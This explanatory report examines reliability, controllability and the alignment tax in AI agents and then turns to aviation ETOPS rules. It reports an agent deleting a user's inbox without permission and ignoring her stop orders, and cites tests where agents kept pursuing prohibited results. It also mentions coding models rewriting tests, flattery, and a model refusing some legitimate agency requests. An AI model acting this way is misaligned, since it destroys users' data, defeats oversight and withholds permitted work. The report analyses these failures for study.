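# Reliability, controllability and capability in deployed AI agents

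## What reliability, controllability and capability mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on outside systems, such as an email account, a code repository or a payment service. Developers mostly describe agents by their capability, meaning what they can achieve, such as the share of test tasks an agent completes or the length of the jobs it can finish. Anyone deciding whether an agent may work unattended also needs to know whether it will do tomorrow what it did today, which engineers call reliability, and whether someone can stop it when it goes wrong, which they call controllability. Researchers disagree about how these two properties relate to capability. The disagreement bears on whether a company that spends a month building a better stop mechanism has held its agent back or improved it.

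### One job, three failures

Suppose someone asks an agent to archive whatever is out of date in an inbox of several thousand messages, keep the rest, and check before deleting anything. The agent might be unable to tell an expired offer from a contract that still needs a signature, and running it again does not help. A more skilled agent might sort the inbox well on Monday, then misfile half of the same messages on Tuesday when given the same instruction. Or an agent might sort well but start deleting messages without asking, and continue after the owner orders it to stop.

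In February 2026 an agent did roughly that to Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. She was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac Mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it to take no action until she said so, but it began deleting anyway. She twice ordered it to stop, in different words, and it kept going until she reached the computer and ended the processes by hand. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her post on X: "I couldn't stop it from my phone." How much she lost is unclear. Tom's Hardware describes a wiped inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) uses the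 more cautious phrase "attempted to delete", and the accounts all seem to rest on Yue's own posts.

The likely cause was compaction, the developers' term for compressing the older contents of a language model's context window to make room. The context window is the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one time, and an agent's window has to hold the emails it reads as well as the conversation with its user. Yue's large inbox filled the window, and her instruction to wait was among the contents that OpenClaw compressed. Ahmed reports that she had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where an instruction of that kind had been enough. Better sorting would not have fixed the agent's failure to behave as well on a large inbox as on a small one, or its failure to stop when she then ordered it to.

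### Accuracy and reliability

Most tests report accuracy, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails the same 20 tasks out of 100 every time from one that fails each task on one run in five, with no pattern. The first agent's owner can learn which 20 tasks to keep back and hand over the rest with some confidence. The second agent's owner can't do this, because any task may fail on any run. If the runs are independent, the second agent will get a given daily task right five days in a row only about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

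Reliability is how consistently and predictably an agent performs across repeated runs and changed conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US government's standards institute, NIST, defines it in more traditional engineering terms as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a set time and under set conditions. These definitions differ slightly. An agent that fails a task on every run would get the highest score for consistent outcomes from Rabanser and colleagues, but it does not perform as required.

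*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it defines failure, states the conditions it covers, and has evidence that applies to those conditions. For the inbox agent, failure would have to include deleting a message without asking, even a junk message, and the conditions would have to include the size of the inbox. Yue's evidence came from a toy inbox, and she relied on it well outside the range of conditions it covered. Such a range is called an operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks in which an autonomous system has permission to act.

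### Reliability and safety

Safety means keeping harm within acceptable limits, including when the system fails. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies how to prevent accidents, has long argued that a reliable system is not necessarily safe. In an interview with MIT News, she recalled that about a week into her first faculty job, a safety engineer at Hughes Aircraft called her about a new torpedo with 15 microprocessors. She told him that it sounded like a reliability problem, and he replied that it was a safety problem.

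Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define reliability as the probability that a component meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. A component that always meets its requirements can still contribute to a disaster if the specification is wrong or if sound components interact badly. Their example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced spurious signals when they deployed during the descent. The software treated those signals as evidence of a landing, as its engineers had intended, and shut the engines down too early, so the lander crashed. The legs and the software both worked, but the designers had not allowed for how they would interact.

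In slides on the USENIX website, Leveson makes the same point about the Boeing 787, whose software met all its requirements even though the requirements were unsafe. Two 787 batteries overheated within two weeks in 2013. One module was meant to vent smoke overboard, and a power unit was meant to shut down electronics when battery voltage fell. The power unit shut down the ventilation along with other electronics, so nothing could direct the smoke out of the cabin.

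A system can also be unreliable and safe. An operator who departs from the written procedure is unreliable under the definition above, but that departure occasionally prevents an accident. Dulac and colleagues observe that following the instructions from their training led operators into an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

Both cases also apply to an inbox agent. An agent with a badly written rule, such as deleting everything more than a year old, will reliably delete the owner's tax records. An agent that halts whenever a message is ambiguous may leave the job unfinished nine times in ten but never lose a message. Halting is safe for this agent because the work can wait, but it isn't safe for every system, since shutting down destroyed the Mars Polar Lander.

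Dulac and colleagues go further and argue that safety and reliability often conflict. They suggest that an aircraft carrier could reduce its accident rate by slowing the pace of landings and flying only in perfect weather with its most experienced pilots, but that this would limit its training for combat. The example supports their claim only weakly, because these changes would harm the carrier's mission but not obviously anyone's reliability as they define it. They argue more convincingly that safety is a property of a whole system rather than of any one part. An engineer can judge a valve's reliability by examining the valve, but whether the plant is safe depends on everything the valve connects to.

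Rabanser and colleagues classify safety differently, as one of four dimensions of reliability, and use the word narrowly to mean limits on how much damage an agent's failures do. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a high average score.

### Controllability

Controllability is how dependably authorised people can stop, override, redirect or restrict an agent while it runs. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines it as the property of an AI system that allows a controller, who may be an authorised human or another external agent, to intervene in the system's functioning. To be controllable, a system must show the controller enough of its state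 for the controller to act, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes.

Yue had only the first of these. She could see that messages were disappearing, but nothing she typed made a difference. ISO/IEC use the term "out of control state" for an unsafe state in which a system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions. OpenClaw was in that state when Yue used her phone, but not when she used the Mac Mini, because ending the processes there worked.

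Controllability therefore depends on where the person is and which controls they can reach. ISO/IEC call the places where someone can apply a control "control points", and some are much better than others. A command that the surrounding software intercepts, or a switch that ends the program, works whatever the model does with its text, whereas a chat message asking the model to stop is just more text for it to process. According to Tom's Hardware, commenters later told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". If they are right, she had a dependable control point but apparently missed it because she phrased her orders differently. A control that depends on exact wording is poorly designed for an emergency. ISO/IEC call the resources and side effects of an intervention the "cost of control". Here, they were Yue's dash to the computer and whatever the agent deleted in the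 meantime.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, add to the two ISO/IEC conditions a requirement that an agent remain as useful as usual when nobody is intervening. Otherwise, an agent that did nothing would count as the most controllable. They also argue that alignment does not ensure controllability, because training can make a model likely to behave well but does not give people a way to stop it at a particular moment. In their tests, agents often acknowledged a restriction and kept working towards the prohibited result.

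Control helps make an agent safe but doesn't guarantee it. An agent that halts on command can still do serious harm before anyone notices, or on the orders of a careless owner. An agent can also be controllable without being reliable, and the reverse. One email assistant might sort half of its inboxes incorrectly but stop immediately when asked, while another sorts correctly for months but has no working stop mechanism.

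### The model and the deployed system

The word "agent" causes some of the confusion over these terms. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that it has no widely accepted definition, and quote two leading developers who emphasize different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". In Anthropic's definition, the model directs its own process and keeps control over how it accomplishes the task. An ISO/IEC glossary (2022) reserves "autonomy" for systems that can change their own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. By that definition, an agent that works only under its owner's control is not autonomous, although people routinely call it that.

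To judge what an agent is fit to do, it helps to separate the model from the system around it. Model capability is what a model can do at its best, with good tools, clear instructions and perhaps several attempts from which someone picks the best. Deployed capability is what people can trust a particular system to do, and that system includes the model's tools, memory and permissions as well as the people who run and supervise it. Pan and colleagues insist on considering the whole system. They describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and takes an incorrect action. As with the Mars Polar Lander, no single component appears to have failed.

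Different people control different parts of such a system. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues from the time of GPT-4, distinguishes the model developer, the system deployer and the user. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds and operates the product around it, and the user sets it a goal. In the paper's hypothetical example, a user wants supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required explicit approval for every action, and the user could have declined to delegate purchasing.

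The failure in Yue's inbox can be broken down in much the same way. The model was probably able to sort email, but the product around it lost her instruction when it compressed the conversation. She had also given the agent permission to delete email, and her only safeguard was that instruction in the chat. Afterwards the agent saved her rule in a memory file, which survives compaction. This keeps the rule from being lost but does not enforce it, as withdrawing the permission to delete would have.

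A deployed system can deserve more or less trust than its model. A mediocre model with read-only access cannot destroy anything, and people can sensibly rely on a service that uses a fallible model if the owner reviews its proposed deletions. A system that gives an excellent model full permissions but has a poor stop mechanism may deserve less trust. That trust also applies only to the configuration that was tested. Pan and colleagues want operators to retest the affected parts whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, because the evidence from the old configuration may no longer be valid.

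Opinions differ on whether capability includes reliability and controllability. One view is that they limit capability, with an agent being as capable as its best performance and safeguards limiting how much of that performance people can use. Another is that they are parts of capability. Shavit and colleagues lean toward this view, since their description of agentic systems includes being "reliable enough" for a reasonable user to trust. A third view is that they are separate from capability and can rise or fall without capability doing the same, as Rabanser and colleagues argue about reliability.

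## Are safety and control a cost to capability or a part of it?

People who see safeguards as a limit on capability can begin with a short piece of mathematics. Let $\Pi$ be all the plans open to an agent, $S$ the plans that its safety rules permit, and $V(\pi)$ the amount that a plan $\pi$ achieves. Every permitted plan also belongs to the full set, so

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi \in S} V(\pi).$$

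Rules that limit which plans an agent may choose can never make the best available plan better. They make it worse only if they forbid the best plan, and the loss is then the difference between that plan and the best permitted one. People who see safety as part of capability can accept this and still ask whether it describes what happens when someone puts an agent to work.

### The case for a trade-off

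A stronger claim is that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, some unsafe agent would achieve more of it. An inbox agent that asks before each deletion clears fewer messages in an hour than one that doesn't, and it is hard to think of a job without a similar tradeoff. Nobody has proved the claim in general, and a proof would need exact definitions of "goal", "agent" and "safely". But if the claim is roughly right, developers who compete to achieve more are under constant pressure to be less safe, even if none of them wants an accident.

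Checks also take time and money, whether or not they change any plan. Someone has to write the tests, run them and pay the reviewers, and customers go without the product in the meantime. Waiting can lead to deaths when AI would replace something dangerous, such as human driving.

US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth drew a practical conclusion from this kind of reasoning in a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and said he wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release. He also told staff to remove "blockers" in testing, certification, contracting and data sharing, and created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In remarks in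 Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he described such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The memorandum contains no estimate of either risk, so its claim about the trade-off is a judgement without supporting evidence.

The inequality compares the best plans, but an agent does not always choose the best plan. Suppose an inbox agent can ask before deleting, which is worth 90 to the owner, or delete on its own judgement, which is worth 100 if it has understood the owner's wishes and −500 if it hasn't. The agent estimates that it has understood with 99% probability, so it values deletion at $0.99 \times 100 - 0.01 \times 500 = 94$ and deletes. If the true probability is 90%, deletion is worth $0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 500 = 40$. In that case, a rule against deleting without permission raises the owner's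 expected result from 40 to 90. The inequality still holds, because asking is the best plan with or without the rule, but it does not show that the rule would help.

The rule's effect also depends heavily on what $V$ counts. If $V$ counts only cleared messages, the rule only lowers it, but if $V$ includes the harm from a missing contract, the rule may remove nothing the owner would have wanted.

### How large is the alignment tax?

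Researchers call the performance, money or time that people give up to make a system safe or aligned the alignment tax, or the safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a November paper on safety training for reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer), contains a formal definition. Let $\theta_0$ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, before safety training, and $\theta$ for the parameters afterwards. If $J_r$ is the model's performance on reasoning tasks, the change is

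$$\Delta_r = J_r(\theta) - J_r(\theta_0).$$

The tax is the size of the drop when $\Delta_r$ is negative, and there is no tax otherwise. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead assumes a loss in its definition, which states that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" some general performance.

Most of the measurements show a loss of capability. The survey describes work by Lin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets, and the dataset that produced the safer model also did more damage to its general abilities. According to the survey, the remedies reduce the loss, but a slight one remains.

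The size of the loss varies considerably between models. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tested two small open models, each at alignment strengths of 0 and 2. At the higher strength, Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 57.0 to 54.7, while Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 82.2 to 65.5. The paper calls the decline in reasoning slight, which is fair for Llama but not for Qwen, which lost a fifth of its score. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen lost about two points and Llama gained a fraction of one. Both models improved on a test of truthfulness, Llama from 54.3 to 61.1 and Qwen from 56.4 to 61.1. Whether the training made Qwen worse therefore depends on whether its owner cares more about mathematics or truthfulness.

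Some of the safety tax comes from poor training methods. Developers often teach a model to reason about safety by having it imitate examples from another model or from human writers. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests the idea that the unfamiliar style of those examples harms reasoning. Its method rewrites the examples to resemble the target model's own output before training. Compared with ordinary training on the same kind of data, average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% better with one safety dataset and 21.2% better with another, and safety was maintained. The model lost more reasoning ability when the examples were further from its own style. *SAVeR$^2$* has the same aim but uses different methods, including choosing training examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding answers that a program can check.

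These results only partly support the trade-off argument. They show that safety training often reduces capability with current methods, but not that it inevitably does. They also concern changes to the model itself, whereas many of the controls that matter for an agent are in the software around it. A switch that ends the program, or an email account that doesn't let the agent delete messages, doesn't lower the model's mathematics score. The main drawbacks of these controls are that they take up people's time and prevent the agent from doing some tasks, which a reasoning benchmark won't measure.

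### The case for safety as a component

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, has argued that safety is an ordinary part of building AI, just as civil engineers have no separate field for bridges that don't fall down. The slides for the final lecture of a 2021 AI course at UC Berkeley, where he teaches, include the line "It isn't 'AI safety' or 'AI Ethics,' it's AI".

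The usual way to build AI is to give a machine a fixed objective and have it achieve as much of that objective as possible. Russell expects this to become untenable in real applications, because people can't completely and correctly specify what they want. He proposes machines that are uncertain about the true objective, and expects them to be "more robust, controllable, and deferential". An agent that isn't sure whether its owner wants a message deleted has a reason to ask, and a reason to accept an order to stop, since the order is evidence about what the owner wants. Under this design, asking and stopping when told make the agent both easier to control and better at its job.

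A stronger claim is that alignment is capability. People leave most of what they want unsaid, so an assistant that cannot infer the rest is a bad assistant, even if it does well on exams. The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback gives this claim some support. The technique began as a way to align models, and it also made language models much more useful to the public, although Lin and colleagues found that it lowered some test scores.

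*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, an essay in the newsletter Thing of Things, also attributes much of what users take for incompetence to misalignment. A coding model that rewrites the tests so that its faulty program passes could leave them alone, but its training rewarded passing tests, which isn't quite what the user wanted. The essay explains made-up answers and flattery in the same way. Training rewarded guessing over admitting ignorance, and raters preferred answers that agreed with them. If this is right, fixing misalignment is a large part of making these products work.

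The US government has made a related argument about defence. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, acknowledges that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. In a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, it says this unpredictability "can make it challenging to use advanced AI in defense" and wherever else lives are at stake. The plan recommends investing in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness, including a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Insurance Journal (2025) notes that this recommendation is in the part of the plan titled "Accelerate AI Innovation". Six months later Hegseth told the US military to clear away blockers in testing. The two documents are compatible if better science makes testing quicker, but they conflict if a commander has to choose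 between fielding a model this month and finding out how it behaves.

### Understanding an instruction and obeying it

The weakest step in the component argument is the one from understanding to obedience. An agent needs to understand what its owner wants to serve the owner well, but it can understand this and still do something else. The agents in Li and colleagues' tests often did so, and a better grasp of language would not have helped them in those cases.

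The Thing of Things essay illustrates this with an imaginary military drone that has shot a child. The drone may have been unable to aim, or it may have learned to shoot people in hats because all the soldiers in its training data wore them. In the second case, better aim would make the drone more dangerous. In the essay's shorthand, greater capability makes an AI system better at pursuing its own goals, which match its owner's goals only if training went well. One reader objected in a comment that this definition of misalignment is so loose that it covers every software bug. That is a fair complaint about the word, but it doesn't change the effect of improving only the drone's aim.

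"Capability" can mean what a system is able to do, or what people are able to get done with it. Under the second meaning, safety and control are part of capability by definition, but so are faster chips and a clearer manual. That meaning is a reasonable choice, but choosing it doesn't help determine whether a particular agent will stop when ordered to, or how many points its safety training took off its mathematics score. By contrast, measuring reliability over successive models can test the prediction that more capable models will become reliable anyway.

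### Two agents and the price of an unnoticed failure

Some of the disagreement goes away once a failure has a price. Suppose a completed task is worth 100 to its owner. Agent A completes 95 tasks out of 100 and never flags its failures, so all five go unnoticed until they do damage. Agent B completes only 88. It flags 11 of its 12 failures, at a cost of 20 each for someone to look into, and misses one. If each unflagged failure costs $L$, the value of 100 tasks is

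$$A = 95 \times 100 - 5L = 9{,}500 - 5L$$

$$B = 88 \times 100 - 11 \times 20 - L = 8{,}580 - L.$$

The agents break even where $9{,}500 - 5L = 8{,}580 - L$, which gives $L = 230$.

| Cost of an unflagged failure | Agent A, value per task | Agent B, value per task |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.0 | 84.8 |
| 230 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| 1,900 | 0.0 | 66.8 |
| 3,000 | −55.0 | 55.8 |

When an unflagged failure costs 100, as a clumsy draft of a routine letter might, B's caution lowers its earnings and its owner should prefer A. At 3,000, A loses 55 per task despite its better score, while B earns 55.8. Between 1,900 and 8,580, A is not worth running but B still makes money, so without flagging the owner would have no agent worth using for the job.

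The example favours B by assuming that it raises no false alarms, although real warning systems do. If B also flagged 30 of its successes, at 20 each, the break-even cost would rise from 230 to 380. The example also works against B by assuming that a flagged task earns nothing. If the 20 paid for a person to finish the task properly, B's 11 flagged tasks would bring in 80 each. B's total would then be $9{,}680 - L$, which beats A at every value of $L$. Whether flagging is a cost or a benefit therefore depends partly on whether anyone is available to take over.

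The owner also has to know $L$ and has to pay it. If an unflagged failure causes 3,000 in damage but the owner pays only 100, A is more profitable for the owner, and other people bear the rest of the loss.

### When safety work speeds up release

Because of that gap between private and public cost, some people who care a great deal about safety object that if safety makes products more usable, safety research will bring forward the release of systems that are still too dangerous. For example, nobody can sell a cleaning robot that occasionally injures a child, so it stays in the laboratory until someone makes it safe enough to sell. It may still not be safe enough for everyone in the house.

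Suppose a company will release a system once it estimates the chance of a disaster is below 5%, because it would bear only part of the damage. The public would want the chance below 1%. The company holds back a system with a 10% chance of disaster, but researchers then reduce the chance to 4%. The company releases the system, and the public faces a 4% risk instead of none. If the company had been willing to release the system at 10%, the same research would have cut the public's risk from 10% to 4%. The objection that safety research can increase the public's risk therefore depends on what the company would have done without the research, which outsiders can rarely find out.

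*A note about differential technological development*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when researchers defend work that advances both alignment and capability by saying it helps alignment more, the work usually does more harm than good. In the post's simplified model, the scarce resource is serial time, the years needed for work whose steps must be done in order, however many people join in. Research that brings artificial general intelligence two years closer uses up two of those years, and a useful alignment result may not make up for the loss.

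The model depends on the assumption that much of the remaining safety work has to happen in sequence, which is hard to check in advance. It is also uncertain how systems fail. If danger grows gradually, each safety improvement reduces harm a little, and small accidents give warning of larger ones. If systems behave well until they pass some threshold and then fail badly, fixing the small failures may remove the warnings and leave the large failure in place. These uncertainties don't count against B in the earlier calculation, but they are a reason not to assume that a useful safety feature must make the world safer.

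### Controllable by whom?

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is about who is entitled to stop an agent, which was not in question with Summer Yue's inbox. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

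In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), defended the two restrictions on different grounds. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, an objection that has little to do with how well the model works. His objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability. He accepted that they might one day prove critical to national defence, but wrote that today's leading systems "are simply not reliable enough" for them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but it had not taken up the offer. The weapons restriction is a practical example of the argument that safety and control are part of capability, because it marks the limit of the conditions in which the model can be relied on to work.

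The Pentagon treated the same restriction as a supplier's attempt to command the military. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" and said he wanted to control the US military personally, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. Hegseth formalized the designation in March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

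Michael had warned in a memorandum of "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no support for this in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). After supplying the model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what the military asks it to do. A deployed model stays the same until a new one replaces it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation unlawful, partly because it punished Anthropic for its speech.

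Anthropic therefore could not stop or redirect an agent while it was running. It did have influence during training, when a developer decides which requests a model will tend to refuse. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. Michael also claimed that Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to phone in real time for permission to make an exception to a restriction, but the court found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

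On September 25, 2026, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation by two votes to one, focusing on training. The statute in that case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, whereas the law at issue in California requires an "adversary". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training restrictions into Claude as manipulation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing work that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but held that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".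 Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The developer sees a trained refusal as a safeguard, while the customer sees it as a loss of control. Calling a model "controllable" leaves out who controls it, and giving one party more control can make another less safe. A model that carries out every lawful order is highly controllable for the Pentagon. But it offers no protection to an American whose location records the government has legally bought and asked the model to analyse, which was one of Amodei's examples. The Pentagon's concern is also reasonable, because a commander who discovers a refusal during an operation cannot retrain the model. Testing before deployment is the obvious way to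 find such refusals, but Hegseth's 30-day target leaves less time for it.

The dispute gives only a rough idea of how much the two restrictions limited military use of Claude and hurt Anthropic's business. Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, they had never held back the military's adoption of Claude. The Pentagon used the company's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The same article quotes Michael complaining on CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader list than the two exceptions in the court record. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars.

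Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (petition quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December the court had not announced a decision, and the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

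## Aviation: how reliability and pilot control decide what aircraft may do

Regulators limit how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from the nearest usable airport, so an aircraft with enough fuel to cross the Pacific may still not be allowed to do it. The limit depends largely on how often engines of its type shut down in flight. Aviation therefore offers decades of evidence on whether safety requirements restrict or extend what a machine can do.

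### From 60 minutes to 370

In 1953 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, recommended that no airliner fly more than 90 minutes from a diversion airport unless it could complete the route with two engines out, which no twin-engine aircraft could do. Most countries set the limit at 60 minutes. ICAO's *EDTO Foundation* (2019) explains that the piston engines of the time were up to 100 times less reliable than modern jet engines, and that they failed more often the harder they were run. A jet engine's failure rate doesn't depend on its size or thrust, so an aircraft with two jet engines is less likely to have an engine fail than one with four.

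The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) measures the 60-minute limit in still air, at the aircraft's cruising speed on one engine. It granted the first exceptions in 1977, for routes in the Caribbean, 25 years after the first jet airliner entered service. The limit had outlasted the engines that justified it and kept twin-engine aircraft off direct ocean routes, which supports the view that safety rules can reduce capability. In 1985 the FAA replaced one-off exceptions with a general procedure, known as ETOPS, for approving longer limits. The dates below come from the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) and the shutdown rates from the FAA's *Appendix K*.

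| Maximum time from an airport | FAA permission | Highest engine shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | Standard rule | None specified |
| 75 minutes | 1977, Caribbean | None specified |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05, with fixes expected to bring it to 0.02 |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 |
| 207 minutes | 2000, North Pacific, in limited circumstances | Same as for 180 minutes at first |
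| More than 180 minutes, in general | 2007 | 0.01 |

The rate is a 12-month average over every aircraft in the world with the same combination of airframe and engine. That fleet normally needs at least 250,000 engine-hours of service before the FAA will consider it. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the expected number of shutdowns in that time is only five, so chance can change the measured rate considerably. The FAA therefore also examines the cause of each shutdown and what the manufacturer has done about it. Airlines also need their own approval. They normally fly the aircraft for 12 months before they can get approval for 120 minutes, and for another 12 months at 120 before they can get approval for 180.

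ETOPS also requires aircraft and airlines to be ready to divert safely when something goes wrong. The aircraft must have at least three independent sources of electricity, and its cargo fire suppression must last for the longest diversion plus 15 minutes. The airline must plan for fuel, weather and an open airport. According to the trade publication Defense Daily, only about one diversion in four results from an engine problem, and half have non-technical causes such as a sick passenger.

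Twins made fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period the shutdown rate fell by more than half, to 0.01 or lower, although the FAA had once thought 0.02 was the best the industry could achieve. The FAA gives ETOPS much of the credit, because manufacturers and airlines had to keep finding and fixing the causes of shutdowns to stay below the limit. The FAA is judging its own programme, and engines would probably have improved somewhat without it. But the requirements did not stop twins from flying further. The Boeing 777 and 787 are now certified for 330 minutes and the Airbus A350 for 370, though in 2019 ICAO counted only about ten airlines allowed to use more than 180.

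Because an airline's engine shutdown rate determines where it can fly, the airline has a reason to keep that rate low. A crew can throttle a troubled engine back to idle, which doesn't count as a shutdown, but Defense Daily warns that this may increase the risk of a violent failure. In *Chapter I General Considerations*, EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, asks manufacturers to list every time a crew reduced thrust below the normal level, so that its engineers can consider more than the official rate.

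When an airline has several engine shutdowns, the FAA looks for a shared cause and can shorten the permitted diversion time until the airline has dealt with it. The FAA does not revoke an airline's approval for a high shutdown rate alone, because one shutdown can sharply raise a small fleet's rate. If each aircraft flies ten hours a day, an airline with ten twin-engine aircraft would exceed 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours after one shutdown in a year, while an airline with 100 could have seven and stay below that rate.

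### The chance of losing both engines

Take an eight-hour flight that is never more than three hours from an airport, with engines that shut down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours, or 0.00002 times an hour. The two engines run for 16 hours between them, so the chance that one shuts down is about

$$2 \times 8 \times 0.00002 = 0.00032.$$

The other engine then has to keep running for up to three hours, and the chance that it doesn't is $3 \times 0.00002 = 0.00006$. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is

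$$0.00032 \times 0.00006 = 1.92 \times 10^{-8},$$

or about 1.9 in 100 million flights. At 1,000 such flights a day, it would happen about once in 140 years. Defense Daily published this result, which it credits to the statistician Pierre Sprey, but mislabelled it as a risk per hour of engine operation.

Dividing the risk by eight gives $2.4 \times 10^{-9}$ per flight hour, slightly below EASA's limit of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ for diversions of up to 180 minutes. EASA set that limit by taking the rate of fatal accidents from all causes, about 0.3 per million flying hours, and allotting one hundredth of it to the independent loss of both engines.

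For longer diversions, EASA uses a more detailed formula. If $T$ is the length of the flight in hours, $t$ the length of the diversion, $C_r$ the shutdown rate in cruise and $M_r$ the rate for an engine working at its maximum continuous power, the risk per flight hour is

$$p = \frac{2\,C_r (T-t)\,M_r\,t}{T}.$$

Engines in cruise shut down at about half the overall rate. After one shuts down, the other has to work harder and shuts down at about twice the overall rate, so the two factors cancel out. For the same flight, the formula gives $1.5 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, slightly lower than the simple sum only because it counts first failures over five hours instead of eight. For a 20-hour flight with a ten-hour diversion and a shutdown rate of 0.01, it gives $10^{-9}$, the level that regulators call "extremely improbable".

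No one could confirm such a figure by waiting for accidents. ETOPS estimates it by multiplying two rates that are each high enough to measure, which is valid only if the engines fail independently.

### One cause, two engines

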